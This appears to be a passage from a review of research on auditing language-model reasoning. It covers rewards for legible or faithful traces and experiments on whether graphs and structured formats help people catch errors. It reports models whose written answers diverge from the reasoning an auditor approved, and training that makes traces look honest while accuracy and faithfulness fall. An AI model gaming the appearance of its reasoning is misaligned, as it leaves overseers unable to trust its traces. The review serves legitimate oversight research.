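On GSM8k+ the share was zero. Its problems redefine the arithmetic signs, so that "+" might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". For Qwen3-4B, running the graph gave the right answer 44 per cent of the time, but the model's written answer was right only 0.2 per cent of the time. In 42 per cent of cases it wrote the answer to the *original* problem. The team concludes that the model had memorised those answers, but the model could equally have worked through its own graph with ordinary arithmetic, which would give the same answers. Either way, an auditor who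 approved the graph would have approved a different answer from the one the model gave.

### Writing for a listener

Another approach leaves the format free and rewards the model if others can follow its reasoning. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, call their version REMUL. A "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. Software cuts the trace after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its lines, and three "listener" models each continue from every fragment without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker's reward is the number of times they reach the same answer as the speaker:

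$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

Here $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is listener $i$'s answer from fragment $j$, so the reward ranges from 0 to 9. Because the listeners only have to agree with the speaker, clear reasoning that leads to a wrong answer gets the full reward. The team therefore trained the model on correct answers in a separate, later step.

They tested the result in several ways. The planted-hint test looked for words in the trace that acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. They also inserted mistakes into the trace and measured how much these affected the answer, which should get worse if it depends on the trace. The table averages the results for Qwen3-14B over four reasoning benchmarks.

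| What the training rewarded | Right answers | Changed answers that acknowledged the hint | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 51% | 66% | 0.70 |
| Right answers only | 54% | 64% | 0.68 |
| Listener agreement only | 48% | 70% | 0.74 |
| REMUL (both, separately) | 53% | 68% | 0.73 |
| Acknowledging hints only | 46% | 78% | 0.67 |

REMUL improved all three measures a little. The model didn't seem to do better with the listeners by giving away the answer at the start, since on three of the four benchmarks it needed more of its trace than before to reach the right answer. A language model's average rating of the traces' legibility also rose from 93 to 94 per cent. The listeners and the rater were all models, so these results don't show that people find the traces easier to follow.

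### Rewarding the look of reasoning

The general objection to all these methods is that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make the appearance a less reliable guide to the reasoning itself. For example, in the last row of the table, training the model to acknowledge hints made it do so much more often, but its answers became less accurate and depended less on the trace. An auditor who measured honesty by how often a model acknowledged hints would have rated the worst model in the table as the most honest.

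Kim and Yang saw something similar in early experiments. When they rewarded only the TRACE score, the model's traces shrank to a single claim with a little evidence and no doubts. When they also rewarded length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was irrelevant to the question. These problems eased only after they added the reward for right answers.

A model can even learn to write traces that have nothing to do with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model on iGSM problems paired with traces from other problems. It answered 82 per cent of new problems correctly, at the lengths it had trained on, while writing traces about quantities that weren't in the question. A model that wrote no trace answered 88 per cent correctly, so the borrowed traces lowered accuracy.

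A model's traces can also be concise because its training examples were. On 15-operation problems, a model trained on traces with no unnecessary steps avoided such steps in 99.9 per cent of its own traces. A model trained on traces that calculated every quantity avoided them in only 40 per cent. A concise trace is therefore poor evidence that the model worked out what was relevant.

However, the listener reward improved measures that it did not directly target, and the TRACE reward raised accuracy on science questions although the training used only mathematics. In both cases, training also used the correct answer, which does not depend on form. This suggests that a reward for form is safer alongside an independent check, and that developers should judge it by measures that the training did not reward.

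Training of this kind may also remove signs of doubt that would help an auditor, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the loss. The TRACE score penalises repeated hesitation, and REMUL's traces contained about a tenth fewer words such as "wait" than the original model's. Some of what disappears may be rambling, but a model trained this way might answer the lorry question with a neat argument for "no" and never write that it had first reached "yes". The auditor would then have less reason to phone the depot.

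## Do graphs help people find errors? A test with 125 students

REMUL's listeners were language models, and few of the teams behind the systems described so far tested them on people. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 125 undergraduates looked for mistakes in short solutions to mathematics problems, shown either as plain text or in one of three structured displays. Students who saw a graph identified the faulty step 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with 66.1 per cent for those who saw plain text. The difference is large, but the graph came with several other reading aids, and the solutions were far shorter and tidier than a reasoning trace.

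### Four displays of the same solution

The problems were grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the solutions, each four to seven steps long, and tagged the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables. A language model then turned each tagged solution into four web pages, following a fixed template for each display.

The project page for *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* shows one problem in four formats. The problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The plain-text display gives the problem, a step-by-step explanation in paragraphs, and the answer. The interactive text breaks the explanation into separate blocks, such as "Width = 60 in ÷ 12 = 5 feet". The pseudo-code display writes each step as a line of a program, such as `width_feet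 = width_inches / 12`, beside a panel that tracks the value of every variable. In the graph, a box for 60 inches leads to a box for 5 feet, another for 120 inches leads to one for 10 feet, and both branches meet at the area of 50 square feet.

The three structured displays also have aids that the plain text lacks. The problem stays visible on the left, above a short summary of the key figures. Each quantity keeps the same colour throughout, and buttons let the reader move forwards and backwards through the steps. The interactive text and the graph reveal one step at a time, while the pseudo-code display shows all its lines together.

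### Nine kinds of planted error

The test used nine kinds of mistake. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had defined them to test whether models can mark mathematics. The examples below are invented, and most concern two lorries that each carry 100 boxes a trip and make two trips a day for two days, 800 boxes in total.

| Kind of error | Example |
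|---|---|
| Calculation | 2 × 100 × 2 = 500 |
| Counting | Thursday and Friday make three days |
| Context value (a figure that differs from the one in the question) | Each lorry takes 120 boxes |
| Hallucination (an invented statement that conflicts with the question) | One lorry stays at the depot on Friday |
| Unit conversion | Two days are 36 hours |
| Operator | 400 boxes a day + 2 days = 402 |
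| Formula confusion | Using the formula for a perimeter to find an area |
| Missing step | The answer is 400, because the solution never multiplies by the two days |
| Contradictory step | One step gives 400 boxes a day and the next uses 600 |

The team prepared 50 solutions with each kind of error and 50 correct ones. A program randomly assigned each student to one display and showed them ten solutions. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of error. Students marked each solution as correct or incorrect and, if they marked it incorrect, typed the number of the faulty step. They had no time limit but could not change a verdict after submitting it. The team dropped four of the original 129 participants because their times were unusually short or long.

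### Results

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three structured displays did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The evidence for the interactive text is borderline, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.045 after correction for multiple comparisons. The structured displays did not differ significantly from one another in verdict accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report only comparisons with plain text for naming the step.

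The graph's effect size for verdicts was 0.51, which is large by the usual rule of thumb, compared with 0.38 for pseudo-code and 0.32 for interactive text. The underlying test pairs every graph reader with every plain-text reader and counts how often the plain-text reader scored higher, with ties counting as half. For verdicts, this count was 221.5. If each group had about 31 students, there were 31 × 31 = 961 pairs, so the graph reader did better in roughly three pairs out of four. For naming the faulty step, the count was 153, so the graph reader did better in about five pairs out of six.

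The evidence that graphs made checking faster is much weaker. Graph readers were about seven seconds faster on average, but the standard deviation within each group was around 40 seconds, and no two displays differed significantly in time. The paper's abstract still presents faster checking as a finding. A more cautious reading is that graph readers were more accurate without being noticeably slower.

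The reported statistics also contain a mistake. Before comparing pairs of displays, the team tested whether the four groups differed at all. The paper gives the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, for naming the step and for time. Three different outcomes are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors. The authors' version of January 2026, which carries the publisher's notice for the IUI 2026 conference, still contains the repeated result. The main conclusions rest on the comparisons between pairs, which have their own figures, but someone should recalculate all three results from the data.

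### Nine faulty solutions out of ten

A student who marked every solution "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90 per cent on verdicts, more than the average in any group. A display could therefore have raised the score just by making students more suspicious. That would be of little use to an overseer, because most steps in a strong model's trace are correct.

The verdict scores do at least show that graph readers caught more of the errors. If $A$ is a group's share of correct verdicts and $c$ is the share of its students who accepted their one correct solution, then the share of faulty solutions it caught is

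$$d = \frac{10A - c}{9}$$

Since $c$ must lie between 0 and 1, plain-text readers must have caught between 71 and 82 per cent of the faulty solutions, and graph readers between 84 and 95 per cent. Even the lowest possible rate for graph readers is higher than the highest possible rate for plain-text readers.

Greater suspicion could still explain that. The scores for naming the faulty step are better evidence, because a random guess would be right only 14 to 25 per cent of the time in a solution of four to seven steps. The graph's lead over plain text is also wider on this measure, at 19 points instead of 12, so graph readers were evidently finding the mistakes and not just more inclined to say a solution was wrong.

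The experiment can't establish how often each display leads people to reject good reasoning. Each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 verdicts per display. ReasonDiag's users would need this information, because most of the red marks they see are false alarms.

The team defends the imbalance by arguing that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, nine correct and nine faulty, and that tired students check less carefully. But not every student had to see every kind of error. Each student could have judged five correct and five faulty solutions, with the kinds of error rotated among students. This would have made the results for each kind of error less precise but the verdict scores much more informative.

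### How much of the gain is due to the graph

The interactive text has the same layout, summary, colours and buttons as the graph, but no boxes and arrows. Correct verdicts were about 7 points higher with interactive text than with plain text, and another 5 points higher with the graph. For naming the step, the gains were about 13 and 6 points. So more than half of the benefit appeared without the graph, and the graph's extra 5 points on verdicts could be due to chance. With about 31 students per display, the experiment was too small to detect a modest advantage for the graph. A larger experiment would be worth running, especially since one with 50 people found the opposite for structured formats.

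It is harder to tell which of the shared aids helped. The step controls may have, because they hide the later steps. In Li and colleagues' tests, language models from 2023 and 2024 found errors more easily when a solution stopped at the faulty step than when it continued to an answer. People may also be less likely to notice a mistake once they have seen it lead smoothly to a conclusion. But students did about as well with the pseudo-code display, which showed all its lines at once, as with the interactive text, so hiding the later steps is probably not essential.

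The students' ratings don't settle the question either. Those who used the graph rated it highly for understanding and for spotting errors, and 97 per cent of them were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people prefer the interactive displays, but each student used only one display, so nobody compared them. The interactive text was the most popular display for future study of mathematics.

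All the graphs also came from solutions already divided into tagged steps and variables. An auditor's tool would have to recover that structure from a raw trace, and even the best model in the ReasoningFlow tests was much less reliable than people at finding links. The experiment's results are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much automatic graphs would help than to a forecast.

The task was also easier than most audits because undergraduates can solve grade-school problems themselves. A student could have ignored the explanation, worked out the answer and then looked for where the two diverged. The team acknowledges the mismatch and compares the students to code reviewers, who check work that someone else has written. That comparison is fair for reviewers who could have written the code, but weaker for people overseeing a model that solves problems they can't. With no solution of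 their own to compare the steps with, they might benefit more from a graph because its links are their only guide, or less because following the links doesn't help with a step they don't understand.

The size of the graph matters too. A graph with seven steps fits on a screen and needs few crossing lines. Users of Chen and colleagues' much larger diagrams sometimes couldn't tell which steps a line connected.

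### Missing steps

Of the planted errors, missing steps are the most similar to unstated premises. A graph might make a missing step easier to spot by showing a box with nothing leading into it, or its neat layout might make the reasoning look complete.

The bathroom problem illustrates the first possibility. On the project page, the interactive text calculates the width as 5 feet and then multiplies 5 by 10, without working out that the length is 10 feet. The missing step was probably cut to fit the page, since the answer is right. The graph has separate boxes for 120 inches and 10 feet. If someone deleted the 120-inch box, the 10 feet would have no visible source, and a reader might well ask where it came from.

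Verdicts did not differ significantly between displays for any of the nine kinds of error, including missing steps. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the structured displays help with errors in general rather than with particular kinds, because they scored higher on most kinds. That may be right, but the tests had too little power to settle the matter. Each student saw one error of each kind, so there were only about 31 verdicts per display on missing steps. With so few verdicts, even a difference as large as the overall one, 73.5 against 85.6 per cent, would not be significant.

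Asking for a step number is also an awkward way to test whether students noticed a missing step. A missing step has no number, so the expected answer must be the step before or after it, and a student who noticed the gap could easily choose the other one.

Language models had a related difficulty in Li and colleagues' tests. The six general-purpose models judged solutions with a missing step to be faulty about as often as solutions with other errors. But when asked to name the type of error, they correctly answered "missing step" only 2.9 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 most often labelled the error in GSM8K solutions with a missing step a "calculation error". These models are long out of date, but the result shows that noticing an argument has gone wrong and recognising that something is missing are separate skills, and an audit needs both. Zhou's experiment didn't test the second skill, because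 students only had to type a step number, not say what was wrong with the step.

A missing calculation is also easier to restore than most unstated premises. Anyone who has read the lorry question knows that the boxes travel on two days and can restore the multiplication, but they can't tell from the question whether the repair will last past Friday.

### Maps of arguments in words

Philosophy teachers have used similar diagrams for much longer, to help students analyse arguments written by people. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week undergraduate seminar that met weekly. Students used software to diagram arguments from philosophy papers, completed sets of mapping problems and received individual feedback. They improved substantially more than a comparison group on the Logical Reasoning section of the LSAT, the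 admission test for American law schools. The test questions are ordinary prose, so some of what the students learned carried over to arguments without a map.

The study was quasi-experimental. It did not assign students to the seminar at random, so more motivated students may have chosen it. Twelve weeks of close reading with personal feedback might also improve reasoning without any diagrams. *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* bases the claim in its title on classroom training with mapping software, and there too it is unclear how much the maps themselves contributed.

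For an audit, the more important difference is who draws the map. A student who draws one has to decide what the conclusion is, which premises support it and what the writer left out. Much of the benefit may come from making those decisions, which an automatic tool makes for the reader. Reading a finished map can help people remember an argument straight afterwards, but finding its faults is a different skill. The classroom evidence therefore supports training auditors to draw maps more than it supports giving them finished ones.

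Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, tested finished maps directly, but the maps showed a model's explanations instead of human writing. In their system, GPT-5.4 builds an argument map with premises, intermediate conclusions, supporting links and objections. The system then produces a graph and a text version from that map, which keeps their content aligned. The boxes in the graph hold only a few words, and readers can hover over them for the full statement or fold away branches. These features came out of sessions with ten people who had tried an earlier version. Several found that full sentences in the boxes felt like reading the text again, and one suggested a limit of three to four layers with three to five boxes in each.

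In the main experiment, 204 people answered verbal and visual reasoning questions using these explanations. The team measured trust calibration, or how well people rely on the model when it is right and reject its answers when it is wrong. This measure penalises both blind trust and blanket suspicion, unlike a test in which nearly every solution is faulty.

On verbal questions the graphs improved calibration, especially on harder questions and for people who scored higher on analytical thinking. On visual questions the graphs made calibration worse. The verbal result is more relevant to traces, and it is encouraging because auditors will mostly use such a tool on hard problems. As in Zhou's experiment, however, the graphs came with other changes, here shorter wording and collapsible branches, so the gain can't be credited to the links alone.

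The students found the graphs more demanding and less satisfying on verbal questions, where the graphs helped, and more engaging and helpful on visual questions, where they did harm. A developer who chose the display that users preferred would have picked the worse one for both kinds of question.

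## Six reasoning formats tested on 50 people

Wang and colleagues found that people preferred whichever display helped them less. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a similar mismatch among six ways of writing out a solution. Its 50 participants liked plans and lists of subproblems but located errors best in plain step-by-step text. This suggests that more structure may not make checking easier, although parts of the finding depend on only two or three responses.

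### The six formats

GPT-5 wrote all the solutions. Each format comes from an established prompting method, and researchers developed most of these methods to make models more accurate, not to help readers. Here is how each might handle the lorry question, with invented wording:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | No, only 800 boxes can leave. |
| Step-by-step text | Two lorries can run. They move 400 boxes a day, so 800 in two days. So no. |
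| Majority-vote chain | Similar text, with a note that four of five sampled solutions agree |
| Plan, then solution | Plan: count the lorries, find the daily total, multiply by the days. Solution: two lorries … |
| Ordered subproblems | How many lorries can run? Two. How many boxes do they move a day? 400. … |
| Reusable template | Capacity = vehicles × load × trips × days. Here, 2 × 100 × 2 × 2 = 800. |

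The direct answers must have included some working, because participants could name a faulty step in them.

The problems came from the benchmarks GSM8K, HotPotQA (questions that combine facts from several passages) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and symbolic puzzles). The team kept a problem only if GPT-5 answered it correctly in all six formats. Of 140 candidates, 27 passed, nine from each benchmark. The solutions were short, averaging 3.8 steps.

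The team planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces from nine of these problems and checked the results by hand. For the six mathematics and puzzle problems, the team planted an error in every format, which produced 36 faulty traces. The other six came from the three HotPotQA problems, where the team planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats because it could change a fact there without altering the source passages.

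Participants came from courses taught by the study's principal investigator. Each worked on three problems from one benchmark and saw every problem in all six formats, in random order. They answered questions about the structure of one solution, looked for errors in another, and rated their trust in the third.

### Finding the planted errors

| Format | Errors noticed | Right step, among those who named one | False alarms on correct traces | Votes for most helpful |
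|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 60% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 3 |
| Step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 11 |
| Majority-vote chain | 43 of 46 | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 13 |
| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 11 |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 7 |

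The other five participants saw no difference. The majority-vote format has more responses because participants judged several of its chains separately.

People noticed more than 90% of the errors in every format. The design probably made this easy, because someone who had just read a correct version of the same problem only had to spot that a figure had changed. An auditor with a single trace has no correct version to compare it with.

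The formats differed much more in whether people found the right step. People did far better with step-by-step text than with plans, and the gap is unlikely to be chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.004). Step-by-step text also clearly beat templates but was hardly better than subproblems, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that structure makes errors harder to locate.

Plans may have done poorly because the same content appears in both the plan and the solution, so a reader could reasonably blame either. A false premise can also make a later calculation look wrong, and participants who named that later step got no credit. Even when participants found the right step, they chose the expected type of error only 43 times out of 109, and in none of the 12 cases involving plans. This suggests that the categories were hard to apply.

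The finding on false alarms is much weaker. Step-by-step text had two and subproblems had five, a gap that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.24). The team would have needed about 110 verdicts on correct traces per format to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, but every format except the majority-vote chain had about 25.

The mix of tasks also differed between formats. Only the subproblem and template formats had faulty HotPotQA traces, so the other four were tested for missed errors only on mathematics and puzzles. The published scores pool the three benchmarks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the task.

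### Structure and trust

To measure understanding of structure, Lim and colleagues asked participants which step changed the approach, which mattered most for the answer, and which introduced an important supporting fact or check. They had no answer key, so they measured agreement on the last two questions with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Format | Named a change of approach | Agreement on the key step | Agreement on the supporting step |
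|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48% | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Step-by-step text | 58% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Majority-vote chain | 45% | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Plan, then solution | 60% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Ordered subproblems | 56% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Reusable template | 64% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The team counts naming a change of approach as a success, but a four-step solution may never change its approach. In that case, "none" is the right answer and a higher score is worse. The low agreement is more informative. People who read the same few steps often disagreed about which one mattered most. The experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed also differed, with some looking at the initial plan, some at key assumptions and some at repetition. A tool that highlights a single key step would therefore leave out what many readers want to check.

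The trust questions used five-point scales. On the middle question, 1 means "I would definitely verify it" and 5 means "I would not verify it".

| Format | Would rely on it | Would not verify it | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3.32 | 1.84 | 3.66 |
| Step-by-step text | 4.04 | 2.44 | 4.12 |
| Majority-vote chain | 3.37 | 2.30 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 3.88 | 2.64 | 3.62 |
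| Ordered subproblems | 3.52 | 2.46 | 3.28 |
| Reusable template | 3.54 | 2.48 | 3.08 |

The ratings give little support to Lim and colleagues' conclusion that the preferred formats combine high trust with little willingness to check. Every average is below the midpoint of 3, so participants leaned towards checking in all six formats. They were slightly less inclined to check plans than step-by-step text, but the gap of 0.2 is very small compared with the standard deviations of about 1.4. They also said they would rely most on step-by-step text, the format in which they located errors best.

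These ratings can't show whether trust was well calibrated either, because the planted errors appeared only in the error-finding task, and high trust in a correct solution is appropriate.

### Interactive steps, tested on 80 people online

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested a format closer to PARC's premise links. The model tags its solution as it writes, dividing it into steps that each state a goal, premises and a partial result. Clicking on part of a step highlights what that part depends on. A user who finds a mistake can type a correction at that step, and the model rewrites everything after it.

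The experiment included 80 people recruited online, not counting those excluded for failing attention checks or repeatedly copying text. Each person checked Llama-3.3-70B's solutions to four GSM8K problems, two correct and two wrong. Of the 80, 37 saw the tagged steps and 43 saw an ordinary chain of thought.

| Measure | Tagged steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
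| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Correct verdicts on the first answer | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers that feedback put right | 36% | 60% |

People found the tagged steps significantly easier to use and more useful, but they didn't check better with them. They scored lower on verdicts and corrections, though both differences could be due to chance. Neither group did well on verdicts, since accepting every answer would have earned 50 per cent, yet both rated their trust above 6 out of 7.

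The last row covers only the people who recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, who were 13 of the 37 shown tagged steps and 24 of the 43 shown ordinary text. The rest, about 65 per cent of the first group and 44 per cent of the second, accepted both wrong answers. This gap falls just short of significance on a simple test, but a developer should want to rule out a real difference before releasing such a tool.

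Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits. The tagged solutions were about three times as long as ordinary ones, partly because of the tags and partly because each step repeats the context a reader needs to check it on its own. A display that links to an earlier premise instead of copying it would avoid some of this extra reading.

### What people like and what helps them

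Participants in Lim's experiment only slightly preferred structure: plans received 13 votes and step-by-step text 11. When asked about particular uses, they most often chose step-by-step text for understanding the steps (21 of 50), tracing the answer (18) and detecting errors (16). They most often chose subproblems for locating an error (13) and for critical evaluation (16), and plans for seeing how steps relate (15) and for deciding confidently whether to trust the reasoning (16).

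The people who favoured subproblems for locating errors weren't badly mistaken, since that format came a close second on that task. The clearest mismatch was for plans, which won the overall vote even though people reading them often blamed the wrong step.

Other studies suggest that liking a display says little about how well it works:

- Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, gave 18 people full DeepSeek-R1 traces as raw text and in two structured views with summaries that open to reveal the original. Seventeen preferred a structured view, and people summarised the model's strategy better with one. But 16 or 17 of the 18 judged the answer correctly in every condition, including raw text.
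- Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, compared three summaries of what a web-browsing agent had done. Here preference and performance agreed. Of the 12 participants' three options, the flowchart was the least popular and had the lowest error-finding rate, while a summary based on the task's specification came top on both.

Readers' confidence is not a reliable guide either. Grunde-McLaughlin's team then built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the existing display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Listing assumptions is similar to writing out unstated premises, so this result is a reason to test whether readers question those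 premises or are merely reassured by seeing them.

### Why the graph experiment came out differently

Zhou and colleagues found a large benefit from structured displays, while Lim and Schröppel found mixed results or none. The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Content across displays | Interactive? | Faulty items | Effect of structure on checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
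| Graphs for 125 students | Same solution redrawn | Yes | 90% | Better |
| Argument maps, verbal questions | Same argument redrawn | Yes | 33% | Better on hard questions |
| Argument maps, visual puzzles | Same argument redrawn | Yes | 33% | Worse |
| Six formats | New text for each format | No | 43% | Worse for plans and templates at locating errors |
| Tagged steps | New text for each format | Yes | 50% | No clear effect |

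The most convincing explanation is that Zhou's and Wang's teams redrew the same content, so all readers had the same claims to check. Lim and Schröppel used a different prompt for each format, which changed the wording, length and division into steps as well as the layout. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect the prompts. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about prompting a model to write in a given format than about mapping an existing trace.

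None of Lim's formats was an argument graph. A plan lists what the model will do next but doesn't show which premises support a result. Subproblems come closer, since each answer feeds into later ones. Among the structured formats, subproblems were also where people located errors best.

Redrawing the same content doesn't always help, however. On the visual puzzles in Wang's experiment, graph readers corrected wrong answers 23 percentage points less often than text readers. The graph described shapes in words, so readers had to translate each claim back into the picture. The type of task clearly matters there, but it can't explain why Zhou and Schröppel got different results, because both used GSM8K.

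Interactivity alone doesn't explain the difference. Schröppel's interactive tagged steps didn't improve verdicts, and Wang's interactive maps helped on one task and hurt on the other. Particular controls might still help. Zhou's displays revealed steps one at a time or tracked variables, whereas Schröppel's main feature was highlighting dependencies.

The size of the benefit probably depends on the share of faulty items, since suspicion alone could have raised the verdict scores of Zhou's students. The extra false alarms in Lim's structured formats are weak evidence of such an effect. In Wang's experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking also became more likely to reject correct answers when they read graphs.

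But suspicion can't explain the whole benefit. It wouldn't help Zhou's students name the right step, and only a third of the explanations for Wang's verbal questions supported a wrong answer. On the hard verbal questions, graph readers followed a wrong answer 20 percentage points less often than text readers and corrected it 18 points more often.

Graphs therefore seem to help when they present the same verbal reasoning more clearly. We don't know whether that holds for long traces, because the solutions in Zhou's study had at most seven steps and those in Lim's averaged fewer than four.

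### A decisive test on long traces

A better experiment would take real traces of several thousand words, complete with abandoned branches, and show the same traces in four ways:

1. the raw text;
2. the text with the question and a summary kept in view and sections that fold, but no links;
3. the same display with premise links that people have checked;
4. the same display with links from an automatic tool, mistakes included.

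Comparing the raw text with the foldable version would show how much the reading aids help. Adding checked links would isolate the benefit of the argument structure, and switching to automatic links would show how much of that benefit remains despite extraction errors. A fifth version could replace the trace with a short reconstruction that includes unstated premises, marks each of them as added, and links every other line to its source.

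In a pilot with four experts, Felder and colleagues dropped a diagram of boxes and arrows because it offered no advantage in dense traces, where lines crossed and readers had to search for the next step. Showing the links only for the step a reader selects may work better than drawing them all.

The problems should be hard enough that participants can't work out the answer themselves. Felder's team used easy questions, so verdicts were almost perfect in every condition. About half of the traces should be sound, and the faulty ones should contain errors the model made itself. Some errors should be visible only in the details. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable, and people could make the same mistake with a tidy map.

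Each participant should see a given problem only once, so that one version can't reveal the error in another. Participants could still use different displays for different problems and compare the displays at the end. The researchers should separately report how many faulty traces people caught, how many sound traces they rejected, whether they named the right step and explained what was wrong with it, how long they took, and how confident they were when wrong.

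The experiment would also have to be much larger. It would need about 290 independent verdicts on faulty traces for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 80 per cent in the share of faulty traces caught. Lim's team collected 173 across all six formats.

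## Can readers tell which steps moved the model?

A reader could find every mistake in a trace and still be wrong about which steps led the model to its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether 80 people could identify those steps, and participants on average did barely better than guessing. What this result means for an audit depends on what the study's measure of influence detects.

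### Deleting a sentence

To find out whether one sentence of a trace influenced a later one, the team deletes the earlier sentence, keeps everything else that came before the later one, and has the model write the later one again. If its meaning changes, it depended on the deleted sentence. In symbols, a target sentence depends on an earlier sentence $a$ if

$$\mathrm{next}(q, T) \not\approx \mathrm{next}(q, T \setminus a)$$

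Here $q$ is the question, $T$ is the trace up to the target sentence, and $T \setminus a$ is the same text without $a$. "Next" is the next sentence the model writes, and $\not\approx$ means the two sentences differ in meaning. The rule does not apply to the sentence just before the target, because the model will write that sentence again if it is removed.

The model always took the most probable next word, so chance could not change the result. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The team counted ratings of 2 or less as a dependence and ratings of 8 or more as no dependence, and ignored the ratings in between.

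The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which each solved the same 15 grade-school problems. The team made 50 questions from these 30 traces. Each question shows a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four changes the target when deleted. Participants had to pick that sentence, and were given a hint showing how the changed target would begin. All participants had a degree and spoke English as a first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

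Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. A scientific background, familiarity with reasoning models and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

Participants scored 38 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 per cent on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score was below chance, which suggests that something in those traces drew people to particular wrong options. But the gap may be weak evidence of a general difference between the models, because everyone answered the same 50 questions and the analysis didn't account for differences in question difficulty.

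On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. This majority choice was right 42 per cent of the time according to the paper's abstract, and 40 per cent according to the main text. For 25 questions the correct figure must be 40 per cent, or ten right answers, because no whole number of right answers gives 42 per cent. Readers can therefore agree and still be wrong, but 25 questions are too few to show how often, since the true rate of correct majority choices could be anywhere from about 21 to 61 per cent.

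### The sprint example

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the four options:

| Marked sentence | Does deleting it change the target? |
|---|---|
| A. "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | No |
| B. A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | No |
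| C. "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | Yes |
| D. "First, let's understand the components here." | No |

Anyone looking for a reason would choose B, the only option that mentions 60 metres. PARC would link the target to B or to the question, but not to C, which asserts nothing about sprints. But without C, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

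B fails the test because the question, which isn't deleted, also gives the length of a sprint. Deletion can miss a reason that appears twice, and long traces often contain repetition. C passes because deleting it changes what the model writes next. Without C, the model would probably still have reached the 60 metres a sentence or two later and arrived at 540. The measure can't confirm this because it covers only the next sentence, not the answer.

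### Reliance on a reason or sensitivity to wording?

Other questions in the test have the same problem. In one, the target is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and deleting an earlier sentence turns it into a calculation that starts "25% of 16 is 0.25". Both are ways of finding a quarter of 16, but the change counts as a dependence. The rating model was instructed to consider a sentence's role in the solution as well as its meaning, so a different method or order can be enough to count.

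Sometimes the influential sentence is a real premise. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the target is that Charleston has 4 times 20 sheep, and the influential sentence is "Seattle has 20 sheep." Most participants chose the other premise, that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. That premise also supports the target, but the trace repeats it just before the target, so deleting the earlier copy changed nothing.

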